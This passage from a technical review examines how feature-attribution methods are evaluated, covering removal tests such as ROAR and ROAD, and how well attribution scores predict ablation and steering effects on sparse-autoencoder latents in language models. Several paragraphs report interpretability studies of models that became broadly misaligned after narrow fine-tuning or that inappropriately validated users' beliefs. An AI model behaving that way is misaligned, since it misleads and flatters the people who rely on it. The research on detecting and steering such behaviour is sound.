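This result is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the one the scores describe. *GANMEX (2020)* objects that ROAR mainly measures how well a method finds the key features of the dataset. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) adds that it concerns which variables matter for a model's accuracy, not for any specific prediction. In the earlier example, where the model computes f = a and b always equals a, if a researcher removes a and retrains, the new model can use b instead. Its accuracy stays the same, so a plot that correctly peaks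 at a fails the test.

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model differs from the original and that redundancy can hide a feature's importance. They argue that a fall in accuracy is still good evidence that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. They test several levels of removal to find the point at which all the inputs in a redundant group have been removed.

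Their demonstration of why retraining is necessary shows the same difficulty. They made a dataset of 16 features that all contain some shared noise, but only four contain the signal that determines the label. They removed the twelve uninformative features first, which they regard as the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, a linear model's accuracy fell quickly, so the bad ranking looked good. With retraining, accuracy held until they began removing the informative features. However, the twelve features are suppressor variables, which the original model can use to subtract the noise. The original model did depend on them, even though ranking them first misrepresents which features contain the signal.

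In *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) found another reason good methods may do badly on ROAR. A feature can have a negative score because it supports a rival answer more strongly. For example, pointed ears might count against "husky" because they favour "wolf" even more. ROAR removes the features with the highest scores first, so the ears stay in the picture and the new network learns to recognise huskies by them. In one example with integrated gradients, Cai and colleagues instead removed the 90% of features with the largest absolute scores, and accuracy ended up 6% lower than with random removal. This fits Hooker and colleagues' finding that squaring the scores, even without averaging, made all three basic methods do slightly better than random.

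Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring features instead of removing them, and retraining only the final layer of the original model. This preserves most of the model being explained. It also took about a hundredth of the time of full retraining. But keeping features may be a less demanding test. When Hooker and colleagues kept the highest-scoring features and retrained the full model, all the methods got similar results.

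### The second repair: hiding the mask

Retraining also creates a problem, because the new network can learn from the shape of the removed area. For example, a model might have to detect whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good attribution method gives the object the highest scores, so the test covers it in grey. The retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the grey patch, and the method gets a low score.

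Rong, Leemann and colleagues showed in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) that this happens with real images. They trained a network on the masks alone, which record which pixels were removed but not their values. With masks from one version of integrated gradients, the network named the object correctly almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full images.

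ROAD ("remove and debias") makes removed pixels hard to spot by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours, plus a little noise. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6 and the diagonal ones 1/12. When neighbouring pixels are also missing, ROAD solves for all the missing values together.

Rong and colleagues then ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. When a fixed colour replaced the removed pixels, the two rankings were unrelated, with a correlation of −0.01. With the new fill, the correlation was 0.61. Retraining also no longer made much difference. The rankings with and without it had correlations of 0.84 and 0.94 for the two removal orders, up from 0.15 and 0.09. Skipping retraining cut the computation by about 99%.

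If two versions of a test agree, the test is consistent, but its ranking may still be wrong. The repair also relies on neighbouring pixels being similar, so it can't be applied to latents, whose order is arbitrary.

### Practice in 2026

Several evaluations from 2026 run the original model without retraining and differ mainly in what they substitute for the removed features. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* removes pixels in 100 steps and replaces them with the dataset's average colour. *Learn to Rank* averages its results over black, average-colour and blurred fills. *READ* runs its tests once with removed regions filled with the video clip's average and once with those regions left out of the model's input. Møller and colleagues follow an older convention of using zeros for deletion and a blurred image for insertion.

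For text, Sarpong and Commey describe two related measures. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the prediction after removing the top k features, and sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those k. A good ranking produces a large fall on the first measure and a small one on the second.

### The fill can decide which method wins

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, compared more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 using 11 fills. The methods' ranking on the deletion test changed greatly from one fill to another.

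They proved that this can happen even for linear models. If the test sets features to zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion get the best possible deletion scores. If it adds random noise to features instead, plain gradients and SmoothGrad do. In each case, the best-scoring methods measure the same thing as the test. Take the earlier linear model, f = 3a + 0.1b − 2c with a = 1 and b = 50. Setting a feature to zero moves the output by 3 for a and by 5 for b. Adding a random number between 0 and 1 moves it by 1.5 on average for a and by only 0.05 for b. The zero test therefore favours a plot that peaks at b, while the noise test favours one that peaks at a.

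Insertion rankings were much more stable across fills, but probably for a bad reason. An insertion test starts from an image of pure fill, and about 80% of the insertion score came from images that the network represented very differently from its training data. A method could do well just by making the image look normal again in few steps. Most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images.

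Picard and colleagues also found that fills that removed more information produced stranger images. A generative model can paint in something realistic, but this may not remove the evidence. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, for example, the generative model may replace the snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues instead used an image designed so that the activations entering the network's last layer are close to zero. This improved the trade-off between removing information and keeping images realistic, but a separate image has to be designed for each model.

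Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested the effect of the fill on a model that classifies breast MRI scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. They tried three fixed intensities as fills, as well as attention masking, which needs no fill because it excludes the patch from the transformer's calculations. The table shows the deletion area, where lower is better.

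| Method | Black | White | Image's minimum | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black patches, HiResCAM looks slightly worse than random, and even the best methods barely beat random. The black was darker than anything in the test scans, so the patches probably affected the model's output wherever they were placed. With attention masking, all three methods are clearly better than random.

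Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout took the top two places every time in Poolpol and colleagues' tests, often with almost equal scores. The fill had much more influence on whether the other methods seemed useful at all. These results point to a slightly different conclusion than the paper's claim that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the fill.

### How much to remove

In *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, Han and Kim (2026) studied models that use a 32-frame ultrasound clip of a heart to estimate the ejection fraction, the share of blood the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. Experts had traced the ventricle in two of the frames. Han and Kim replaced the ventricle with pixels sampled from elsewhere in the scan and compared the effect with that of replacing a control region of the same size.

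| Frames altered | Effect of ventricle ÷ effect of control | Cases where neither the ventricle nor the highest-scoring region mattered |
|---|---|---|
| The two traced frames | 0.95 | 95% |
| All 32 frames | 2.0 | 62% |

Altering the whole clip shows that this model uses the ventricle. Someone who altered only the two traced frames would have concluded that it doesn't, because the other 30 frames contain much the same information. This is the same redundancy as in min(1, a + b), spread over time. A second model depended on the ventricle more strongly, with a ratio of 6.0 when all the frames were altered.

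Han and Kim removed a region that experts had chosen. They criticise deletion and insertion curves for assuming that the attribution ranking is meaningful when the curves are meant to test it. This seems too harsh, since a meaningless ranking should do no better than a random one. Their approach does have an advantage, because it can reveal that a model depends on a region the plot missed.

A test also has to remove the same amount for every method. Some tests for language models keep each word with a probability equal to its attribution score, so a method with higher scores keeps more of the text. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that on film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and integrated gradients kept 18. Random scores then did better than integrated gradients (0.132 versus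 0.089) on a test of whether the remaining words were enough to preserve the output.

Their correction raises each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method has the same average probability of keeping a word. Integrated gradients then beat random scores on these reviews. But most methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than half of the words, so the results are weak evidence that the few tallest bars marked the right words.

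### Maps made to score well

Someone can also design a map to do well on these tests. Møller and colleagues train a network to produce scores with a good insertion curve, and report that the network also does well on other measures, including a randomisation test. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (Zhang and McMillan, 2025) shows how optimising for insertion can go wrong.

Searching for the map with the best insertion curve for each image produced maps with an average insertion area of 0.849 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.563 for Grad-CAM. But the maps were fragmented, and the method worked almost as well starting from an all-black image, where it got the convolutional networks to predict a chosen class at least 93% of the time.

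To find out how the partly restored images produced the right answer, Zhang and McMillan identified the internal channels that supported the prediction on the original image. They switched off channels one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal most reduced the probability of the answer, until that probability had halved. They then repeated the insertion test with those channels off. The optimised maps kept 82% of their insertion score on ResNet-50, while other methods kept 38% to 46%. Images restored using the optimised maps had therefore mostly produced the same answer through other channels.

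The deletion test gave some sign of this. The optimised maps had a deletion area of 0.207 on ResNet-50, worse than Grad-CAM's 0.139. As a fix, Zhang and McMillan propose blocking any optimisation step that would move an internal activation further from its value on the original image. With this change, the share of the score kept fell to 42% and the insertion area was 0.590, still slightly above Grad-CAM's.

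The channel test is limited because setting channels to zero can put the network in an unnatural state. A version for transformers also did not distinguish the optimised maps from those of two ordinary methods. The study shows that a map can have a very good insertion curve and still misrepresent how the model reached its original answer, but it does not show that every method trained on insertion scores has this problem.

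### What a good curve supports

A good deletion curve supports the claim that removing a group of features in ranked order, with the chosen fill, lowered the output faster than removing features in random order. It is much weaker evidence about any single peak. For example, a 100-step curve for a 224 by 224 pixel image removes about 500 pixels at each step, so the test never removes the highest-scoring pixel alone.

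Swapping the tallest bars in an attribution plot may not change the result of a removal test. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which either of two features is enough to tell two classes apart. Accuracy falls only when both are removed, so the remove-and-retrain test (ROAR) gives the same result whichever of the two has the higher score.

Even the best possible insertion curve can go with an unnecessary peak, as it does for the missed payments in the loan application.

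## How well scores predict interventions on internal features

Removal tests judge a whole ranking, but researchers can check a single peak inside a language model by changing that latent or component and rerunning the model. Four recent studies compared scores with such interventions, with very different results. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) found that gradient-based scores almost always predicted whether ablating a latent would raise or lower the output. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found attribution a good way to choose latents for steering. Xie and Al-Moubayed found only a weak relationship between scores and measured effects, and *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) found no relationship or a negative one.

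Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the studies compared. An attribution score estimates how one edit at certain token positions affects one output, but the intervention may involve a different edit, different positions, or a different output.

| Study | Same output? | Same edit? | Same tokens? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | right sign for 91–97% of ablations that had an effect |
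| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | no | no | partly | more effective latents in the top 100 than in a list based on activations |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | no | no | in one test | correlations of 0.20–0.28 with the size of steering effects |
| Nadaf | yes | no | no | average correlations of −0.26 and −0.03 in two models |

Dupre la Tour and Mossing got a good result despite a poor match, partly because their test was easier. They checked whether one list of 100 latents contained more useful ones than another, while Xie and Al-Moubayed and Nadaf checked whether the scores ranked all the tested features correctly. A method can find several of the strongest features and still rank the rest badly.

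### Ablating one latent at a time

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2, and Llama 3.1 8B on tasks such as naming a country's capital and adding two numbers. They set one latent to zero at every token after the first and measured the change in the log-probability of the answer. The gradient prediction is the attribution patching score for the same edit, summed over the same tokens.

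They compared this with a linear probe, which learns how the log-probability varies with the latent's activation at the final token across ordinary prompts.

| Model | Gradient has the right sign | Probe has the right sign | Correlation of gradient prediction with real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

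The percentages exclude ablations that had no effect. On the Gemma models, the gradient predicted the direction of an effect much better than its size.

The probe got the sign right in only 17% to 35% of cases, below the 50% expected by chance, partly because it reads only the final token. It therefore predicts no change for a latent that is inactive there, which Guo and colleagues count as a wrong answer. This affected about a third of the cases they examined on GPT-2 and the Gemma models. Probes that average over the prompt's tokens mostly avoid the problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases. The gradient's advantage therefore seems real, but the 17% to 35% figures understate how well probes would do with matching token positions.

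Like conditional Shapley values, probes can also give credit to a latent that the model doesn't use if it rises and falls with one that the model does use. For latents that Guo and colleagues selected by activation, a small steering step typically had only 3% to 5% of the effect that the probe implied.

Averaging activations and slopes before multiplying them can also make gradient scores misleading. Suppose a latent's activation is 4 on one prompt, where the slope is 0.5, and 0 on another, where the slope is −0.5. Multiplying the average activation by the average slope gives 2 × 0 = 0. But ablation lowers the output by 2 on the first prompt and 0 on the second, for an average of 1. The error from multiplying the averages was larger than their product in 52% of cases in GPT-2 and in 17% to 39% of cases in the other models.

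### The "Turkish" example

In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method called FDFI selected 39 latents for this task and ranked latent 102779 first and latent 99439 only 23rd.

Setting latent 102779 to zero changed the probability only slightly, to 0.353. Setting latent 99439 to zero raised it to 0.403, although this edit changed the activations only a quarter as much. A plot of FDFI's scores would peak at latent 102779, which had almost no effect on this answer.

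FDFI's ranking was based on how latents' activations vary with the output across prompts, not on gradients, so this is not a failure of gradient-based attribution. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations of the log-probability, and the actual changes were 0.015 and 0.201.

Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it is only an illustration. None of the ablations changed the model's top answer. On a similar prompt about Italy, the researchers removed ten latents that attribution had selected. The predictions for the individual latents added up to a rise of 0.316 in log-probability, but it fell by 0.066. Accurate predictions for single latents do not guarantee an accurate prediction for a group.

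### How far the prediction extends

Gradient scores should predict the effects of very small steering steps well, so larger steps are a harder test. Guo and colleagues checked how often each method's top-ranked latent had the largest response per unit of steering across 28 combinations of model and task. Choosing a latent at random would be right in about three of the 28.

| Size of steering step | Gradient attribution | FDFI | Probe |
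|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 standard deviations | 17 | 3 | 2 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 times the maximum activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

At five times the maximum, the gradient was wrong by more than half its own size for 65% to 74% of the latents FDFI selected. When steering is this strong, the tallest bar is not a reliable way to identify the most effective latent.

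### Choosing latents to steer

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (OpenAI, 2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that had learned to give bad advice on a narrow topic and then misbehaved much more broadly. The researchers initially ranked 2.1 million latents by how much their activations had risen, and tested the top 1,000 by steering. The ten that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour had ranks of 10, 31, 55, 89, 249, 269, 274, 340, 401 and 573. Testing only the top 100 would have missed six of them.

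Dupre la Tour and Mossing ranked latents by attribution instead. Their first case study examined a model that had become broadly misaligned after being trained to give inaccurate health information. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad answers, each pair answering the same prompt, and selected the 100 latents whose attribution scores were most elevated for the bad answers. The second case study used 148 pairs from a model that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately.

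They then steered with each latent, subtracting its direction in the misbehaving model to see if the behaviour would decrease and adding it in a separate, well-behaved model to see if the behaviour would appear. GPT-5 graded the new answers. In both case studies, these 100 latents included more that could change the behaviour than the 100 latents whose activations differed most between the two models. The average change was also larger.

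Pushing a model hard in any direction can change its answers, so a latent's effect has to be compared with the effects of random latents. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's plots therefore show the typical range of effects from random latents as a grey band. An effect inside the band is no evidence that a latent is special. Some random latents will also have effects outside the band. If it covered 95% of random effects, for example, about five in every 100 random latents would fall outside it, so a few effects outside the band in a list of 100 latents would mean little.

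The "provocative" latent had the highest attribution score in both case studies and was also the strongest of all the tested latents for steering towards either behaviour. It increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%. If attribution rank were unrelated to steering strength, the top-ranked latent of 100 would also be the strongest for steering only 1% of the time.

These results are good evidence that attribution finds latents that can change a behaviour, but weaker evidence that the same latents caused the original bad answers. The scores estimate how moving a latent to its average on the prompt would affect the log-probability of answers the model had already written. The experiments instead pushed the latent up or down and graded new answers, and the upward steering used a different model from the one that produced the scores.

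Guo and colleagues tested selection more closely by choosing sets of up to ten latents on some prompts and ablating them on others. Sets chosen by gradient attribution had larger effects than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe coefficients in all 28 combinations of model and task. They also had larger effects than sets chosen by differences in average activation in 24 of the 28, although not on average for Gemma-2-2B. Their advantage over sets chosen by FDFI was too uncertain to show that attribution was better.

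*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) also found that choosing the latents with the highest activation-based scores was not the best way to steer. But activation differences sometimes do predict the effects of interventions. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026), researchers edited camera images to give a driving model a reason to stop. The latents that responded most to the edits also tended to change the model's braking as expected when the researchers strengthened them directly.

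### Scores for a probe, effects on GPT-2

Xie and Al-Moubayed trained two probes to predict whether a film review was positive from GPT-2 Small's latents at the last token. One probe was linear, and the other was a small neural network that used 116 latents. For the neural network, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a version of gradient times input correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80.

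They then steered GPT-2 with each of the 116 latents and measured the margin between "wonderful" and "awful". The size of a latent's score correlated only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of its effect, and the sign of the score did not predict the direction of the effect.

Xie and Al-Moubayed rightly conclude that agreement between attribution methods is not evidence that the methods have found the latents that matter to the language model. But their result does little to show whether the methods explained the probe correctly. The scores describe the linear probe perfectly, because moving a latent to its baseline changes the probe's output by exactly that latent's score. GPT-2 may use different latents to choose its next word than the probe does for its output.

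The correlations were also weaker because the scores describe the last token, while steering was applied at every token. Steering only at the last token raised the correlation between scores and the size of the effects from 0.21 to 0.28 for SHAP and from 0.15 to 0.28 for integrated gradients.

Averaging probably explains part of why the scores failed to predict the direction of steering effects. For the linear probe, a latent's average score is its weight times the difference between its average activation in the reviews being explained and in the baseline reviews. Both sets were random samples from the same dataset, so this difference is mostly sampling noise, and the sign of the average score is close to random. The probe's weights don't depend on this difference, and their signs did help predict the direction of steering effects, with a correlation of 0.41.

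### One sentence or an average

In another test, Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated latents in 100 individual sentences. They compared the effects in each sentence with SHAP scores for that sentence and with SHAP scores averaged over 2,000 sentences. The table shows the average rank correlations.

| Probe and latents tested | Size, one sentence | Size, average | Direction, one sentence | Direction, average |
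|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, all candidates | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Linear, active latents only | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.14 | −0.31 |
| Neural network, all candidates | 0.35 | −0.22 | 0.10 | −0.24 |
| Neural network, active latents only | 0.08 | 0.37 | 0.09 | −0.44 |

Across all candidates, scores for the individual sentence predicted the size of effects much better than average scores did, largely because a latent with a large average score is often inactive in a particular sentence, and setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. Among active latents, the two kinds of score predicted about equally well for the linear probe, and average scores predicted better for the neural network. Averaging may therefore help to identify latents that matter across many sentences.

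Scores for the individual sentence still predicted direction better than averaged scores did, but correlations of 0.09 and 0.14 are too weak to justify trusting the sign of any one bar. The negative correlations for averaged scores are hard to interpret because the same 20 top latents, with the same noisy signs, were among the candidates for every sentence.

### Insertions and deletions

Xie and Al-Moubayed also tried edits with a known effect on sentiment. They deleted the only positive or negative word in a sentence, or added a short clause such as "it was awful" to a neutral one. They checked whether attribution scores could distinguish between latents whose activations had changed and others chosen at random. The measure is the probability that a changed latent has a higher score than an unchanged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

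SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions but 0.520 for deletions. GPT-2's margin moved in the expected direction for 70% of insertions and 77% of deletions, so the model did respond to the deleted words. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents.

Position may be another reason, since an insertion put the emotional word at the end of the sentence, right beside the token whose latents the study scored, while a deleted word could have been anywhere. The study also found a correlation of 0.54 between SHAP scores and ablation effects for insertions, compared with 0.25 for deletions. It ran these ablations on the edited sentences, where the deleted word was absent and latents that had responded to it might no longer be active.

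### Direct and total effects

Nadaf studied two reward models, which grade answers so that developers can train other models to give better ones. A reward model adds up the outputs of its attention layers and MLP layers (layers of neurons), and computes the reward from the total at the last token. Ignoring a final normalisation step, the reward is

r = b + w · (e + c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ)

where e represents the input token, each c is one layer's output, and w and b are fixed. The **direct contribution** of a layer is w · c. It leaves out anything the layer does by changing the inputs of later layers.

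Activation patching measures the **total effect**. If patching replaces c with c′, the change in reward is

w · (c′ − c) + the sum of w · (change in output) over all later layers

Early layers can have a large total effect with almost no direct effect, because later layers depend on their output. *The Hydra Effect* found this pattern in a language model. Self-repair can instead make the total effect smaller than the direct effect. In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, an attention head contributes 0.5 directly to the correct answer's logit, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, because later components make up the other 0.3.

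In Skywork, one of the two reward models, the last three MLP layers had the largest direct contributions to the reward on a pair of answers from the test data's helpfulness category. These contributions were 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91, but the layers' patching effects were close to zero. The first two MLP layers had the largest patching effects, at 30.31 and 11.53. Across six comparisons in the two models, the correlations between direct contributions and patching effects ranged from −0.45 to 0.13.

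Nadaf explains this by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating for a missing late layer. But redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP layer, because no layer comes after it to compensate. By the equation above, patching that layer should have an effect close to the difference between its direct contributions to the two answers.

Mismatched token positions are a more likely explanation. Nadaf's software calculates direct contributions at each answer's last token, but it patches position by position, only up to the length of the shorter answer. If the rejected answer is shorter, the preferred answer's last token keeps its original activation. Patching the last MLP layer then has no effect on the reward, however much that layer contributes.

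The large effects of early layers are also hard to interpret. Patching the first MLP layer replaces information about the words in one answer with information about those at the same positions in another, which could easily leave the model with a garbled mixture. The effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average reward difference between preferred and rejected answers in the helpfulness category, which was 6.4. Each comparison also used only one pair of answers.

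The study therefore shows that direct contributions can be a poor guide to patching effects, but it does not show that late layers are unimportant. It also has little bearing on attribution patching, which estimates the total effect because its gradients pass through the later layers.

The two quantities are sometimes similar. *Successor Heads* (2023) studied attention heads that map an item in a sequence to the next one, such as Monday to Tuesday, and found that the largest part of their effect was direct. Direct contributions are probably most useful near the output, since *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) notes that they become less reliable further from it.

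### What steering and ablation establish

Even a well-matched intervention answers only one question about a latent.

| Intervention | What a large effect supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Steering up in a model without the behaviour | Strengthening this direction can produce the behaviour | The push may be far stronger than anything that occurs naturally |
| Steering down in a model with the behaviour | Weakening this direction can prevent the behaviour | The push can suppress a behaviour that the latent did not cause |
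| Ablation | The latent's activity affected the output on these inputs | Other components may hide or exaggerate its role |

Steering a latent up too strongly can make a model incoherent, and a grader may mistake some of the nonsense for misbehaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* therefore adjusted the strength for each latent so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), steering up failed because a latent in a small test model pointed in the opposite direction to the feature it represented. Steering pushed the output below zero, where a ReLU set it to 0, so the measured effect was exactly 0 and could easily have been taken to mean that the latent did nothing.

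Steering a latent down by a fixed amount differs from removing its activation. If a latent has an activation of 1 and a researcher subtracts 3, the result is −2, which may have effects of its own. The same subtraction changes the model's activations even when the latent was inactive.

The effect of steering a latent up also does not always predict the effect of steering it down. In OpenAI's study of helpful-assistant latents, many could restore good behaviour in a misaligned model when steered up at a fixed strength of 0.4 times the typical size of the activations. Steering the same latents down in the original model often did little to make it misbehave.

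This can happen in a simple invented model that misbehaves when m − h is above 1.5, where m is the activation of a harmful latent and h is the activation of a helpful one. The original model has m = 0 and h = 1, and the misaligned model has m = 2 and h = 0. Raising h to 1 in the misaligned model lowers m − h from 2 to 1, which stops the misbehaviour. Lowering h to 0 in the original model raises m − h only from −1 to 0, so the model still behaves well.

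Ablation is closer to a test of what the model used, because it removes only activity that was present. However, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* argues that later neurons may already be offsetting a component's effect before anyone removes it. Suppose a component adds 1 to the output and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.6. Ablating the component also removes that subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.4. This is the correct total effect, but it understates the component's direct contribution.

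### Labels and effects

Even a large steering effect does not determine how to label a latent. Dupre la Tour and Mossing labeled their top latent "provocative", which describes its steering effects rather than the political texts that activate it most.

They also used the logit lens, which compares a latent's direction with the directions that raise the logits of particular words. The closest matches included "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", which fit the steering results better than the political texts do. But the logit lens skips all the layers between the latent and the output, so its results are evidence only of direct effects.

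The texts that activate a feature may not match the effects of steering with it, because the autoencoder's encoder determines which texts activate the feature, while steering uses the feature's direction in the decoder. Later layers may use that direction for something the activating texts do not make obvious.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured this difference in two Gemma 2 models. Both of their scores use the 20 words that the logit lens links most closely to a latent. The input score is the share of the latent's most activating words that are on this list. For the output score, they strengthen the latent and measure how much the probability of a word on the list rises after the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

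Few latents had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores in the last third. One early latent was active on the word "primary", but steering with it either had no effect or made the model repeat "school". A later latent had an input score of zero, yet steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

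Arad and colleagues report that removing latents with low output scores made steering two to three times better on a benchmark, compared with the benchmark's published results for autoencoders. In their own runs, the filter raised the score by a factor of 1.9 at one layer (from 0.29 to 0.55) and 1.2 at another (from 0.39 to 0.47). Even so, running the model once with each latent strengthened takes little compute and avoids relying on the activating texts.

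Labels based on activating texts could also lead researchers to overlook important latents. In OpenAI's study, the ten latents that best restored good behaviour included one labelled "sad news", because it was most active on expressions of grief and remorse, and another labelled "formal documentation". Someone who read only the labels would have had little reason to test either.
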